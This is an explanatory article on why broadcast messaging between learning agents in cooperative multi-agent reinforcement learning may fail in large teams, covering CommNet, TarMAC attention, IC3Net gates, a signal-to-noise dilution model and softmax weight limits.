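# Why broadcast messaging fails in large teams of learning agents

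## Broadcast communication in teams of learning agents

Broadcast communication is the simplest way for a team of artificial agents to share information. At every step, each agent sends a message to every other agent. Researchers study it mainly in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to do a task together. Intended applications include networks of self-driving cars and teams of search-and-rescue robots, where no single machine senses the whole scene. Each message is a vector, a list of numbers, and the agents learn what to put in it during training, along with the rest of their behaviour.

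Broadcasting often works well in small teams. Researchers disagree about whether it still works in large teams and about the cause when it fails.

### The cooperative learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one run of the task). In the cooperative case, several agents act in the same world. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines this case as one in which all the agents receive a single, joint reward.

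The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's possible actions, and the reward the agents share. It also specifies the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions, and the probability that each agent will make each observation. At each time step, all the agents act at once, the world changes, the team receives its reward, and each agent gets a new observation that shows only part of the state. An agent can remember its own observations and actions, but it has no access to what the others have observed.

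This last restriction makes the problem hard. If every agent saw the full state, a single planner could find the best joint action for each state, and every agent could look up its own part. Amato notes that the computation needed to solve that easier problem exactly grows polynomially with the problem's size, while with partial views it grows, in the worst case, roughly as an exponential of an exponential.

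Agents can get around this restriction by sending messages. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state, since otherwise they have nobody to inform or nothing new to report. Amato cites a 2002 result by Pynadath and Tambe: if messages are instant, noiseless and use no resources, no policy beats one in which every agent sends its observations to all the others at every step. An ideal decision-maker can ignore useless facts, so receiving them does no harm. If broadcasting fails, then, the cause must be the resources messages use, what happens to them on arrival, or the learning.

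Most work in the field uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which usually takes place in a simulator, the algorithm can draw on every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives. The agents also commonly share one policy network, a neural network that each agent runs a copy of, which leaves far fewer parameters to learn. Foerster and colleagues explain that the copies still behave differently because they receive different observations and so build up different internal memories. Each copy can also take its agent's index number as an input, which lets it specialise.

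*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates a drawback of shared rewards with two agents gathering resources on a grid. Agent A observes a resource and moves away from it just as agent B collects one. The team scores +1, and training may then reinforce A's mistake. Working out whose action earned the reward is the credit-assignment problem, and messages make it harder because a message may also have earned or lost the points.

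### CommNet, the standard broadcast design

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, the design that most later work starts from or argues against.

1. Each agent j passes its observation through an encoder, a small neural network, which outputs a hidden vector h_j. In the traffic experiments this is a list of 50 numbers.
2. Each agent receives the plain mean of the other agents' hidden vectors: c_j = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ h_i, where the sum runs over every agent i other than j.
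3. A further network, the same for all agents, takes h_j and c_j together and outputs an updated hidden vector for agent j.
4. After a fixed number of such rounds, a decoder turns the agent's latest vector into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

Suppose three agents hold the vectors (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). In step 2, the first agent receives (0, 2), the second (1, 0) and the third (1, 2). The third agent cannot tell from (1, 2) which teammate held which vector.

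A mean is useful despite that loss because it has the same length for any team size, so cars can enter and leave while the system runs. The order of the senders also makes no difference. Laying the incoming vectors end to end would keep all the information, but with 50 numbers per message, an agent would take in 450 numbers in a team of 10 and 4,950 in a team of 100. A network built for one size could not accept input from the other. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, found that systems which join messages this way use very short messages and only a few agents. A sum would share the mean's advantages, but it would tend to grow with the team. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the scale steady.

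The mean also suits backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing an error backwards through each calculation that led to it. This requires that small changes in the inputs produce small, computable changes in the output, as they do with a mean. When a receiver acts badly, the error passes back through c_j into the network that produced each sender's vector, so the training algorithm can compute how a different message would have altered the outcome. Without this path, senders have to find useful messages by trial and error. Foerster and colleagues explain that this is slow because a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and otherwise training discourages the sender from sending it again.

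Sukhbaatar and colleagues demonstrated the design on a game with five levers. The simulator draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, each agent knows only its own identity number, and the five must all pull different levers. After reinforcement learning, teams with messages pulled 94 per cent of the maximum number of distinct levers, against 59 per cent for the same agents with the messages set to zero. This game is the easiest case for a mean, which gives all senders equal weight, because there were only five vectors and each one mattered to every agent.

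Averaging also gives all receivers nearly the same message. If S is the sum of all N agents' hidden vectors, agent j receives c_j = (S − h_j)/(N − 1), so two agents' incoming messages differ only because each leaves out the receiver's own vector. A sender in CommNet cannot address a particular teammate.

CommNet began as a single large network controlling the whole team. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019) note in *TarMAC* that separate machines could in principle run separate copies, because each agent needs only its own state and the average of the incoming messages. However, each machine would need an instant connection to every teammate at every step.

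### The traffic junction

Researchers have most often compared such designs on a task that also comes from the CommNet paper. Cars drive through a four-way junction on a 14-by-14 grid. At each step a new car may enter from each of the four directions, with at most ten cars on the grid at a time, and the simulator assigns it one of three routes. A car's two actions are gas, which moves it one cell along its route, and brake, which keeps it where it is. Two cars collide when they occupy the same cell.

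The team loses 10 points for each collision. At every step, it also loses 0.01 points for each car, multiplied by the number of steps since that car arrived, so the penalty grows the longer a car is delayed. A car that stood still for an entire 40-step episode would lose the team about 8 points, less than one collision. Any episode with a collision counts as a failure. An easier version has two one-way roads and at most five cars, and a harder one has four connected junctions and up to twenty cars.

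In the original version, a car observes the three-by-three block of cells around it and can send messages to all the other cars. The less the cars can see, the better the task tests communication. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, removed sight altogether, so that a car knew only its own location and could not solve the task without messages. In the original experiments, CommNet still succeeded 90 per cent of the time with blind cars.

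A blind car one cell short of the junction must choose between gas and brake. The choice depends on whether another car will occupy the cell ahead at the next step. Cars move one cell at a time, so only a car already in that cell or next to it can be there. That usually means one or two cars, perhaps one approaching from the side road and one stopped in front. A car that plans several steps ahead has reason to consider a few more. The rest of the ten may be waiting on a far arm of the junction or driving away from it. Their messages are irrelevant, meaning that they would not change the receiver's best action.

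The relevance of a message depends on the receiver as well as the sender. A car entering the junction from the west matters to the car about to cross its path from the south, but not to one that has already left. Das and colleagues make the same point with a rescue team, in which a report of smoke from the kitchen is useful to the fire-fighter and nearly meaningless to the bomb-defuser. Letting the sender stay silent does not solve this problem, because one teammate needs the message and another does not.

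Trained cars behave as though few messages matter. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most of the vectors CommNet cars sent were close to zero, although the hidden states behind many of them were not. The signal was stronger at one location on each incoming road. In runs with only two cars, certain vectors appeared when one car was at a particular place, and they coincided with the other car braking where it risked a collision. On the larger map with several junctions, Das and colleagues found that cars gave the most weight to messages from cars that had crossed one junction and not yet reached the next.

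Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the near-silence may result from the broadcast channel itself: "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand." But CommNet's design doesn't force cars to be quiet, so training alone produced the sparse pattern of messages on a channel open to everyone, at least with ten cars.

### The claim about large teams

In a team of N agents, each agent sends to the N − 1 others, so broadcasting uses N(N − 1) links per step. That is 90 links for ten agents, 380 for the twenty cars of the hard junction, and 9,900 for a hundred agents, which is 110 times as many as for ten. If only two senders matter to each receiver, 20 of the 90 links carry something useful in the team of ten, and 200 of the 9,900 do in the team of a hundred.

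The cost of all this traffic is not in dispute. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, calls all-to-all broadcasting impractical at scale because of bandwidth, delay and processing. Inside a simulator the cost of averaging is slight, since the program can add up all the hidden vectors once and subtract each agent's own. The more interesting claim concerns learning, and would hold even if messages were free. Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, gave it its best-known form:

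In a large team, agents that receive everyone's messages cannot tell the valuable information from the rest. Communication then barely helps, and it can even make it harder for the team to learn to cooperate.

The second sentence makes a much stronger claim. Testing it requires comparing a broadcasting team with a no-communication baseline, the same agents trained without any messages. A loss to a team with a better design does not show that the broadcasting team's messages do harm.

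The claim is now widely repeated. Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, write that there is "no doubt" that agents can be "flooded by information" as their number grows, and Maisonhaute and colleagues (2026) repeat the point, citing Jiang and Lu. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 publications, warns of redundancy and noise in large fully connected teams but reports that fully connected designs consistently outperform agents without communication. The tests have often stayed small. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, still use CommNet as a baseline and the traffic junction as a test, and describe ten cars as "very challenging".

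Researchers take four positions on the claim that broadcasting fails in large teams. Supporters of the claim hold that irrelevant messages drown out useful ones, and that agents should therefore learn to select, by attention (a mean with learned, unequal weights), by gates that decide whether an agent speaks, or by targeting particular receivers. Singh and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training with one average reward for the whole team, which prevents agents from learning what their own contributions were worth, a difficulty that grows with the team. Advocates of sparse networks want agents to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, so that it reaches the whole team over few links. Others hold that broadcasting is sound, as the theoretical result on free messages suggests, and that the failures come from particular ways of merging messages or training agents.

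## The case that irrelevant messages drown out useful ones

Jiang and Lu object that CommNet averages messages with equal weight for every sender, although some senders matter far more to a given receiver than others. Their example is a navigation task in which 50 agents have to occupy 50 landmarks, and each agent sees only its three nearest teammates and four landmarks. An agent heading for a landmark needs to know if a nearby teammate intends to take it. Messages from the far side of the map are much less useful to that agent, and in a large team most messages come from far away. Jiang and Lu regard these distant messages as noise that interferes with the agent's decision, and they blame them for the poor results of broadcasting teams in that task.

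The ATOC paper also questions whether unequal weights are enough. BiCNet, a broadcast design that passes messages through a recurrent network, in effect takes a weighted mean. The paper argues that BiCNet also becomes less able to distinguish the agents that matter as the team grows. ATOC instead has agents communicate in small temporary groups.

Das and colleagues object to "one-size-fits-all" messages for a related reason. A smoke warning should get a high weight for their fire-fighter and a weight near zero for their bomb-defuser, but a plain mean gives it the same weight for both. *VAIN* (2017), a system for predicting what the members of a group will do, predates both papers and already aimed to average only information from relevant agents, such as those nearby or especially influential.

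### How the signal shrinks as the team grows

Jiang and Lu make the argument in words, but a simple model shows how large the effect could be. The model covers one receiver and a single number in its incoming message. Of the N − 1 senders, k are relevant, and each contributes the same signal, s. The other N − 1 − k send values unrelated to the receiver's decision. These values average zero, are independent of one another, and have a standard deviation (the typical size of their fluctuations) of σ.

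1. The relevant senders together contribute k·s to the sum.
2. The irrelevant values partly cancel. For independent values the variances add, so the standard deviation of their sum is σ·√(N − 1 − k).
3. The mean divides both of these by N − 1.
4. The factor N − 1 therefore cancels, and the signal-to-noise ratio is k·s / (σ·√(N − 1 − k)).

With three relevant senders and s = σ, the results are as follows.

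| Team size | Irrelevant senders | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong guesses | Samples needed, relative to a team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.22 | 27% | 1 |
| 50 | 46 | 0.44 | 41% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.31 | 44% | 16 |

The fourth column is based on three assumptions: the relevant senders all transmit s when there is danger and zero when there is none, both cases are equally likely, and the noise follows a bell curve. A receiver that uses the best possible cut-off guesses wrong 27 per cent of the time in a team of ten, and does little better than chance in a team of a hundred.

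Fluctuations in the irrelevant senders' messages cause the damage, and they do so equally whether the receiver sums the messages or averages them. Averaging also shrinks each sender's share, from a ninth in a team of 10 to a ninety-ninth in a team of 100, but this is harmless because N − 1 cancels and the receiver's network can scale the number back up.

The model supports Jiang and Lu's claim that communication barely helps more strongly than their claim that it can impair learning. A receiver can learn to put almost no weight on useless messages and then behave like an agent without them, so dilution alone should lower a broadcasting team's performance only to the no-communication baseline. Any further harm would come during training, because the noise affects every agent's decisions from the first episode and the training algorithm needs samples to learn which inputs deserve weight. Since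 the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, detecting the same signal takes 16 times as many samples in a team of 100 as in a team of ten. A broadcasting team could therefore trail one that doesn't communicate for a long time, or for the whole of a fixed training budget.

The formula also assumes that the relevant messages all point in the same direction, which raises the ratio. If each carries a different fact, a single sender's signal competes with the other N − 2 messages, and the ratio is 0.35 at N = 10 and 0.10 at N = 100. Agreement is plausible when senders have seen the same thing. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares messages from three agents hunting prey on a small grid. Messages from agents that had just spotted the prey resembled one another significantly more than messages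 from agents that had not.

### Does the number of relevant senders stay fixed?

The ratio falls as the team grows only if the number of relevant senders, k, grows more slowly than the square root of the team size, N. If a third of teammates are relevant, k is 33 in a team of 100, and the ratio rises to about 4. Between 11 and 12 relevant senders would be enough to keep it at the ten-agent level.

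In traffic the assumption is sound, because only so many cars fit in the cells next to a given car. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (2023), a study of household electricity demand, gives similar evidence. Agents trained in a team of ten then managed 50 houses. They did badly when they heard from very few neighbours, and their performance levelled off at about seven or eight. The study warns that extra neighbours can reduce the weight of important messages, but this result doesn't show a decline. The agents also used TarMAC's learned weights, so the result is little evidence about a plain mean.

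In other tasks, nearly every agent's messages are relevant. Das and colleagues had four agents search a 50-by-50 picture for coloured shapes. When all four were looking for red, any discovery was useful to everyone, and the agents succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time whether they averaged messages or targeted them, against 83.6 per cent without messages. When two agents were looking for red, one for green and one for blue, targeting reached 85.8 per cent and averaging 82.4. That gap fits the argument, but it is about the size of the error margins, and averaging still did 13 points better than no messages. Jiang and Lu themselves tested a task in which 50 agents push one heavy ball, where information from any side may matter, and there CommNet did better than agents without messages.

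### Are the irrelevant messages independent?

Agents that share one policy network tend to act alike in similar situations, as Jiang and Lu observe of neighbours, and their messages are probably alike too. Similar messages cancel each other out less than independent ones do. If every pair of irrelevant messages has a correlation of just 0.1, the ratio drops from 1.22 to 1.00 in a team of ten, and from 0.31 to 0.09 in a team of a hundred. In this respect, assuming independence overstates how well broadcasting works.

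Correlation between irrelevant messages can also help the receiver. If every car far from a junction sends the same vector, those cars shift the mean by a constant, which the receiver can learn to subtract. The harm from irrelevant messages therefore depends on how much of their content the receiver can predict from its own situation.

Two experiments come close to the model by feeding agents random messages. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) tests agents that must reach their goals without colliding, and replaces each message with a random vector 20 or 50 per cent of the time. Success rates fell in teams of 48 and above, while teams of up to 32 could still solve the simpler tasks even at 50 per cent. Dilution predicts this pattern, but replacing a message also deletes its content, and the agents in this design communicate only with neighbours.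 *CoMIX* (2023) added agents that sent random bits to a team that learns which messages to use, and the team's use of the channel barely changed. This suggests that agents able to choose can disregard pure noise, although channel use does not measure how well they did the task.

### Can receivers undo the averaging?

The model's weakest assumption is that useful and useless content are added into the same number. A message is a vector, so it can hold different facts in different positions. Suppose each cell of road on the traffic map has its own position in the vector, and each car writes a 1 in the position for its cell and zeros elsewhere. The mean, multiplied by N − 1, is then a map of occupied cells. A car can read the positions for the cells around it and ignore the rest, so distant cars add no noise to what it reads, whatever the size of the team. However, the vector needs as many positions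 as there are facts to report.

Agents can learn codes that don't need a separate position in the message for each label. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, used a one-step game in which two labels are drawn from a larger pool each round. Each agent receives one of the two and must state how many teammates hold the same one. With three agents and 24 possible labels, messages of 16 numbers were too short to give each label its own position. Agents that averaged messages still answered correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, against 84.7 per cent for those that used attention.

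To see how, the researchers examined a smaller version with eight labels and messages of four numbers. The agents used only two of the four numbers, one following an exponential curve across the labels and the other a logarithmic one. Each receiver heard two teammates, and with this code almost every pair of labels produced a distinct mean. Only two pairs had nearly the same mean, 0.05 apart on a scale that ran up to about 12.

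Such codes have a mathematical limit. Suppose two senders hold the numbers 3 and 5. The sum, 8, could equally come from 4 and 4. If each also sends the square of its number, the receiver gets 8 and 34, and only 3 and 5 fit both. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) proved the general rule in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*. For a receiver to be able to compute every continuous function of M numbers, where their order does not matter, from a sum of vectors, the vectors need at least M positions, and M are enough. CommNet's vectors have 50 positions, so the guarantee no longer holds in teams larger than 51, even if each sender has only one number to report.

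The limit also applies to simple, useful functions such as the maximum, which an agent needs to find how close its nearest rival is. But the theorem concerns only exact answers. If each sender transmits the exponential of its number, the largest term dominates the sum, and one position is enough to approximate the maximum, provided that the receiver can read very large and very small values precisely. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) raises the same practical worry about networks that merge messages by summing. In theory a sum may distinguish every possible set of inputs, but it can distort the distances between them so badly that very different sets look almost the same. A plain mean has the added problem that it cannot tell two senders from four that repeat the same values, unless the receiver knows the team size.

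Vanneste and colleagues also enlarged the team, using three labels and 16-number messages. Under averaging, the share of correct answers fell from 100 per cent with three agents to 93 with eight, 56 with sixteen and 38 with twenty-four. Under attention it fell to 36 per cent with twenty-four agents, and teams of that size without messages scored under 7 per cent. Every message in this game bears on the count, so accuracy can fall as a team grows even when no messages are irrelevant. The researchers point to the number of possible answers, which grows with the team.

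### Why silence is only a partial answer

Senders with nothing useful to report could learn to stay silent, as CommNet's cars mostly did. In the model, this works well when few agents have information that any other agent needs. If only one irrelevant sender in ten speaks at any moment, the ratio in a team of 100 rises from 0.31 to 0.97, close to the level of a team of ten.

But relevance, as at the traffic junction, belongs to a pair of agents. Ding and colleagues give a graded measure of it, the influence of agent j on agent i:

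I(j on i) = D( P(aᵢ | actions of all the others) ‖ P(aᵢ | actions of all the others except j) )

Here P is the probability of each of agent i's possible actions aᵢ, given everyone's observations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose car i is equally likely to go or brake when it ignores car j, but 90 per cent likely to go once it takes j's action into account. Then j's influence on i is 0.37. If j is two junctions away, its action changes nothing and the influence is zero. The formula measures the effect of j's action as a proxy for the value of hearing from j.

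If each of 100 cars has three neighbours that need its message, every car must broadcast, and each receives 96 irrelevant messages. Singh and colleagues' gate does not solve this because, as *When to Communicate* (2026) describes it, each agent makes one yes-or-no choice at each step that applies to all receivers. The sender may also not know enough to decide whether to send a message. Guo, Shi and Fan (2023), in *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism*, argue that an agent cannot judge whether its information is useful to a teammate it cannot see.

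This shows that silence is not enough, but not that broadcasting fails. All receivers get nearly the same mean, but each combines it with its own hidden state, so two cars can use different entries of the same vector. Whether they learn to do so depends on the vector's size and on training. One result from Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggests that distant messages did little harm among up to twenty cars on the map with four junctions. Cars that heard only teammates within a certain range failed in 21.1 per cent of episodes, against 22.5 per cent with full broadcasting and 26.9 per cent with no messages. The gap between local and full communication is well within the variation between training runs.

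### Noise, computation and channel capacity

Arguments against broadcasting often combine three problems: irrelevant information, communication load and computation. Jiang and Lu criticize useless information along with high bandwidth, long delays and heavy computation, and Maisonhaute and colleagues discuss computational demands and information overload together. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

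In the dilution model, irrelevant messages add noise to the receiver's decision. The amount of noise depends on how many irrelevant agents send messages and how the receiver merges them. The noise would remain even with a perfect channel and unlimited computing power.

In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and the computation needed to process them grows with that number. Taking a plain mean of the messages adds little computation, but processing each one separately adds more. *s³* (2026) counts the same N − 1 messages per agent in teams of language-model agents, where each message uses up part of a fixed limit on text.

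Channel capacity concerns the amount of traffic, which is the number of links times the length of a message. If 50 agents each sent every other agent a vector of 128 numbers, the size of the internal states that ATOC agents share, the team would deliver 313,600 numbers at every step. With 100 agents it would be about 1.27 million. The physical channel also adds noise, as Pina and colleagues stress, but this noise corrupts messages in transit and damages relevant ones as readily as irrelevant ones.

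Das and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the amount of data agents send and the noise from irrelevant messages are separate problems. On the hard traffic junction task, cutting the content of each message from 64 numbers to one hardly reduced success, so the team could save most of its capacity without stopping any agent from sending. TarMAC's learned weights, which address the noise, increase the amount of data sent. Every agent still sends to every other, and each 32-number message carries 16 more numbers that receivers use to judge its relevance.

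In CommNet, an agent's message is its own hidden state, so shortening the message also shrinks the agent's memory, which makes it hard to study message capacity separately. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) removes this link by passing each agent's encoded observation straight to its own policy and compressing only what goes to teammates.

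## How agents can select messages: attention, gates and temporary groups

A receiver can give an irrelevant message little weight, or the sender can hold it back. Weighting reduces the noise but not the traffic. Holding messages back reduces both, but the sender has to judge what a teammate needs without access to that teammate's observations. Three systems from 2018 and 2019 introduced the methods that most later work adapts. TarMAC has receivers weight messages, IC3Net gives each sender a gate that can block its messages, and ATOC gathers nearby agents into temporary groups.

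### How TarMAC weights messages

TarMAC replaces CommNet's plain mean with attention. One step of communication runs as follows.

1. Each agent updates its hidden state, a list of 128 numbers, from its new observation and the last merged message it received.
2. From that state it computes an outgoing message in two parts. The value (32 numbers) carries the content. The signature (16 numbers) encodes the kind of agent that the content is meant for.
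3. It sends both parts to every other agent.
4. Each receiver j computes a query, q_j, from its own hidden state. The query has 16 numbers, like the signature.
5. The receiver scores each sender i. It multiplies the query by the sender's signature position by position, adds up the products and divides by 4, the square root of 16. The score is high when the two lists of numbers match.
6. Softmax, a function that turns scores into weights, gives each message the weight α_ji = exp(score_ji) / Σ exp(score_jl), where the sum runs over all the messages l. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
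7. The merged message is the weighted mean of the values: c_j = Σ α_ji × v_i.

The three agents in the CommNet example hold the vectors (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). If the third agent gives these messages, including its own, scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The agent then receives about (1.6, 0.4), instead of the (1, 2) it would receive in CommNet. A teammate with a different query would get a different mix of the same messages.

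Senders and receivers don't identify each other. For example, a car can direct a message at cars driving from west to east without knowing which cars those are. Das and colleagues observed this in an episode where four agents were looking for coloured shapes. When agent 2 passed over something blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, started attending to agent 2's messages and later reached the shape. Agent 2's signature probably encoded the colour and its value encoded the position. Receivers also weight their own message, which helped most when an agent had already reached its goal and had nothing more to learn from the others.

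Agents can also exchange messages twice before they act. After the first round, each agent combines the merged message with its hidden state, computes a new signature, value and query from the result, and repeats steps 3 to 7. The second query can therefore reflect what the agent has just heard. For example, a car that learns in the first round that the road ahead is blocked can then give more weight to messages from the cars behind it.

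### What TarMAC gained in its tests

In the coloured-shape search, attention did better than averaging only when the agents had different goals, and the gap was about as large as the error margins. When all four agents searched a smaller picture for red, attention scored 99.8 per cent and averaging 99.7, compared with 95.3 without messages.

The traffic junction gave larger differences. These are success rates for cars that could see the cells around them:

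| | Easy junction (up to 5 cars) | Hard junction (up to 20 cars) |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9% | 97.1% |

Attention had almost no room to improve results on the easy junction. On the hard one, TarMAC with a single round beat CommNet by 5.7 points. With standard errors of 3.4 and 3.2 points, that lead is only a little larger than chance variation between runs could produce. A second round added a further 12.5 points, which is well outside the margins and far more than longer messages added. A third round added nothing. The comparison doesn't include a version of TarMAC that averages messages over two rounds, so it is unclear how much of the two-round result of 97.1 per cent depends on the weights and how much on the second exchange.

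The third test put four agents in simulated 3D houses, where each had to find a fireplace using only its own camera view. An episode succeeded if all four were within half a metre of it after at most 500 steps. Agents without messages succeeded 62.1 per cent of the time, agents that averaged their messages 64.3 per cent, and TarMAC agents 68.9 per cent. Their average journeys took 186.5, 101.3 and 82.5 steps respectively, so messages without attention accounted for most of the time saved. Attention still seems to have helped a little, even though all four agents had the same goal. This may be because agents that had not yet seen the fireplace had nothing worth reporting, so a message's relevance depended only on its sender.

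None of these teams had more than twenty members. The tests show that receivers can learn useful weights from the team's reward alone, without examples of which messages matter, but not whether they can do so in a team of a hundred.

Attention also does not reduce the number of links, and a second round doubles the number of messages. A team of 100 has to compute 10,000 scores per round, one for each receiver and message. Wittner concludes that attention handles noise well but that pairwise scoring makes it harder to scale to large teams.

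### How softmax weights shrink in a large team

Softmax weights sum to 1, so every extra message reduces the weight on the others. Suppose one relevant message scores d higher than the other N − 1 messages, which all have the same score. Its weight is then e^d / (e^d + N − 1). Keeping that weight at 0.9 requires d = ln(9(N − 1)).

| Messages (N) | Weight with a lead of 4 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
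|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 9.1 |

The right-hand column grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of messages. The weights fall much faster if the lead stays the same. Real scores also vary, which lowers the relevant message's weight further. If the irrelevant scores have a standard deviation of 1, a few come close to the relevant score by chance, and the relevant message's weight among 100 messages drops from 0.36 to about 0.25.

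*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved in general that if all the scores lie within a fixed range of width δ, no weight among n items can exceed e^δ/n, so every weight must shrink towards zero as items are added. The result concerns "sharp" functions, whose output depends on a constant number of inputs however many there are. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp in this sense, unlike taking its average. A car's decision is also sharp if the car needs to hear from only one or two others, whatever the traffic.

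They also trained a small network with one attention head (one set of queries and weights) to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It picked out the right item clearly at that size, but its weights became more uniform as the set was repeatedly doubled. A network can learn larger scores, but it needs larger parameters to produce them, and the researchers argue that forcing parameters to grow encourages overfitting. They measured the range of scores in Google's Gemma 2B language model while it read a file of about 4,000 tokens. The range averaged 5.7 across the attention heads and ran from 2.3 to 14.8. By the formula above, a head with a lead of 5.7 can keep a weight of 0.9 on one item among about 34, and a head with a lead of 14.8 can do so among about 290,000. Sharp attention over large numbers of items is possible, but the typical head in that model didn't have the range for it.

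The relevant message's falling weight, taken alone, overstates the harm to a team of agents. In the dilution model, the relevant message gets a weight of e^d / (e^d + N − 1) and each irrelevant one gets a weight e^d times smaller, so the signal-to-noise ratio is (s/σ) × e^d / √(N − 1). With s = σ and a lead of d = 4, the ratio is 18 for 10 messages, 5.5 for 100 and 1.7 for 1,000, compared with 0.33, 0.10 and 0.03 for a plain mean. Attention with a fixed lead of 4 therefore gives a ratio about 55 times higher than averaging at every size. Even among 1,000 messages, the receiver can still make out the relevant one, although its weight is only 0.05.

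Going from 10 messages to 1,000 makes the relevant content reach the receiver about 17 times weaker. A network trained in the large team can learn to amplify this signal or to produce larger scores, but one trained with ten agents and then run with a thousand has had no chance to learn either. So the softmax limit matters most for zero-shot transfer, which means running a trained team at a new size without further training.

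Experiments outside multi-agent learning support this reading. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) set the weights of an attention layer by hand for the card game SET, where the layer must find two cards on the table that complete a set with a third. The layer's scores were correct, but its temperature was tuned for 8 cards, which form 28 possible pairs. Temperature is a number that divides the scores and so controls how sharply softmax picks out the best one. The layer failed from 48 cards up, and 48 cards form 1,128 pairs. When the sharpness grew with the logarithm of the number of pairs, the same layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards.

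In a second test, a network trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 was only 42 per cent accurate on sets of 4,096. Mohsenvand then kept the trained weights but replaced the soft reading with a hard one, and accuracy rose to at least 99.96 per cent at every size. The network had learned the right comparisons, but softmax had blurred them. Veličković and colleagues warn that hard reading can lower a trained network's accuracy, since the wrong item may have the highest score. Hard reading probably worked here because the network compared items directly inside the layer. In ordinary attention networks, Mohsenvand found errors of a few thousandths of the full range in the learned scores, which did no harm among 16 items but determined the result among thousands.

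*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) addresses this by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so that the same lead in score is enough at any size. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC did badly or failed to train in some experiments. The paper replaces the shared total with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each message, using a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of the message's score, so a relevant message keeps its weight however many others arrive. The small weights on irrelevant messages still add up, though, and their combined noise grows with the square root of the team size.

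Softmax never gives a message a weight of exactly zero, so it can't remove the message's noise completely. *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems* (2020) replaces softmax with a function that can output zeros, and treats a link between two agents as one the team can cut if its weight is zero. Cutting links would reduce traffic as well as noise. But the weight depends on both agents, so they must exchange some information before either can determine that the link is unnecessary.

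### Gates that decide whether to speak

A gate acts at the sender's end. Singh and colleagues built theirs into IC3Net, which keeps CommNet's averaging and adds one decision per agent. At each step a small network takes agent i's hidden state h_i and outputs two probabilities, one for speaking at the next step and one for staying silent. The agent draws its choice, g_i, which is 1 or 0, and each receiver j gets

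c_j = C × Σ (g_i × h_i) / (J − 1)

where the sum runs over the other agents, J is the number of agents currently active and C is a learned matrix. The divisor counts silent agents too. If three of 99 teammates speak, the receiver gets their sum divided by 99, which is a small vector but a clean one, because the silent agents contribute no noise.

Training the gate is harder than training the messages. A choice between 0 and 1 cannot change by a small amount, so backpropagation cannot pass a gradient through it. IC3Net instead trains the gate with REINFORCE, which tries out choices at random and makes a choice more likely when the reward that followed was high. This training signal is noisy because the reward also depends on everything else the agents did in the episode.

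Singh and colleagues studied what the gates learned in a hunting game on a small grid, where predators with limited vision search for a stationary prey. In these runs the prey also had a gate and earned reward for every step on which no predator had caught it, and it learned to keep quiet. Predators that competed for the reward sent messages while searching and stopped once they reached the prey. When the predators' rewards rose with the number of them that had reached the prey, they left their gates open almost all the time.

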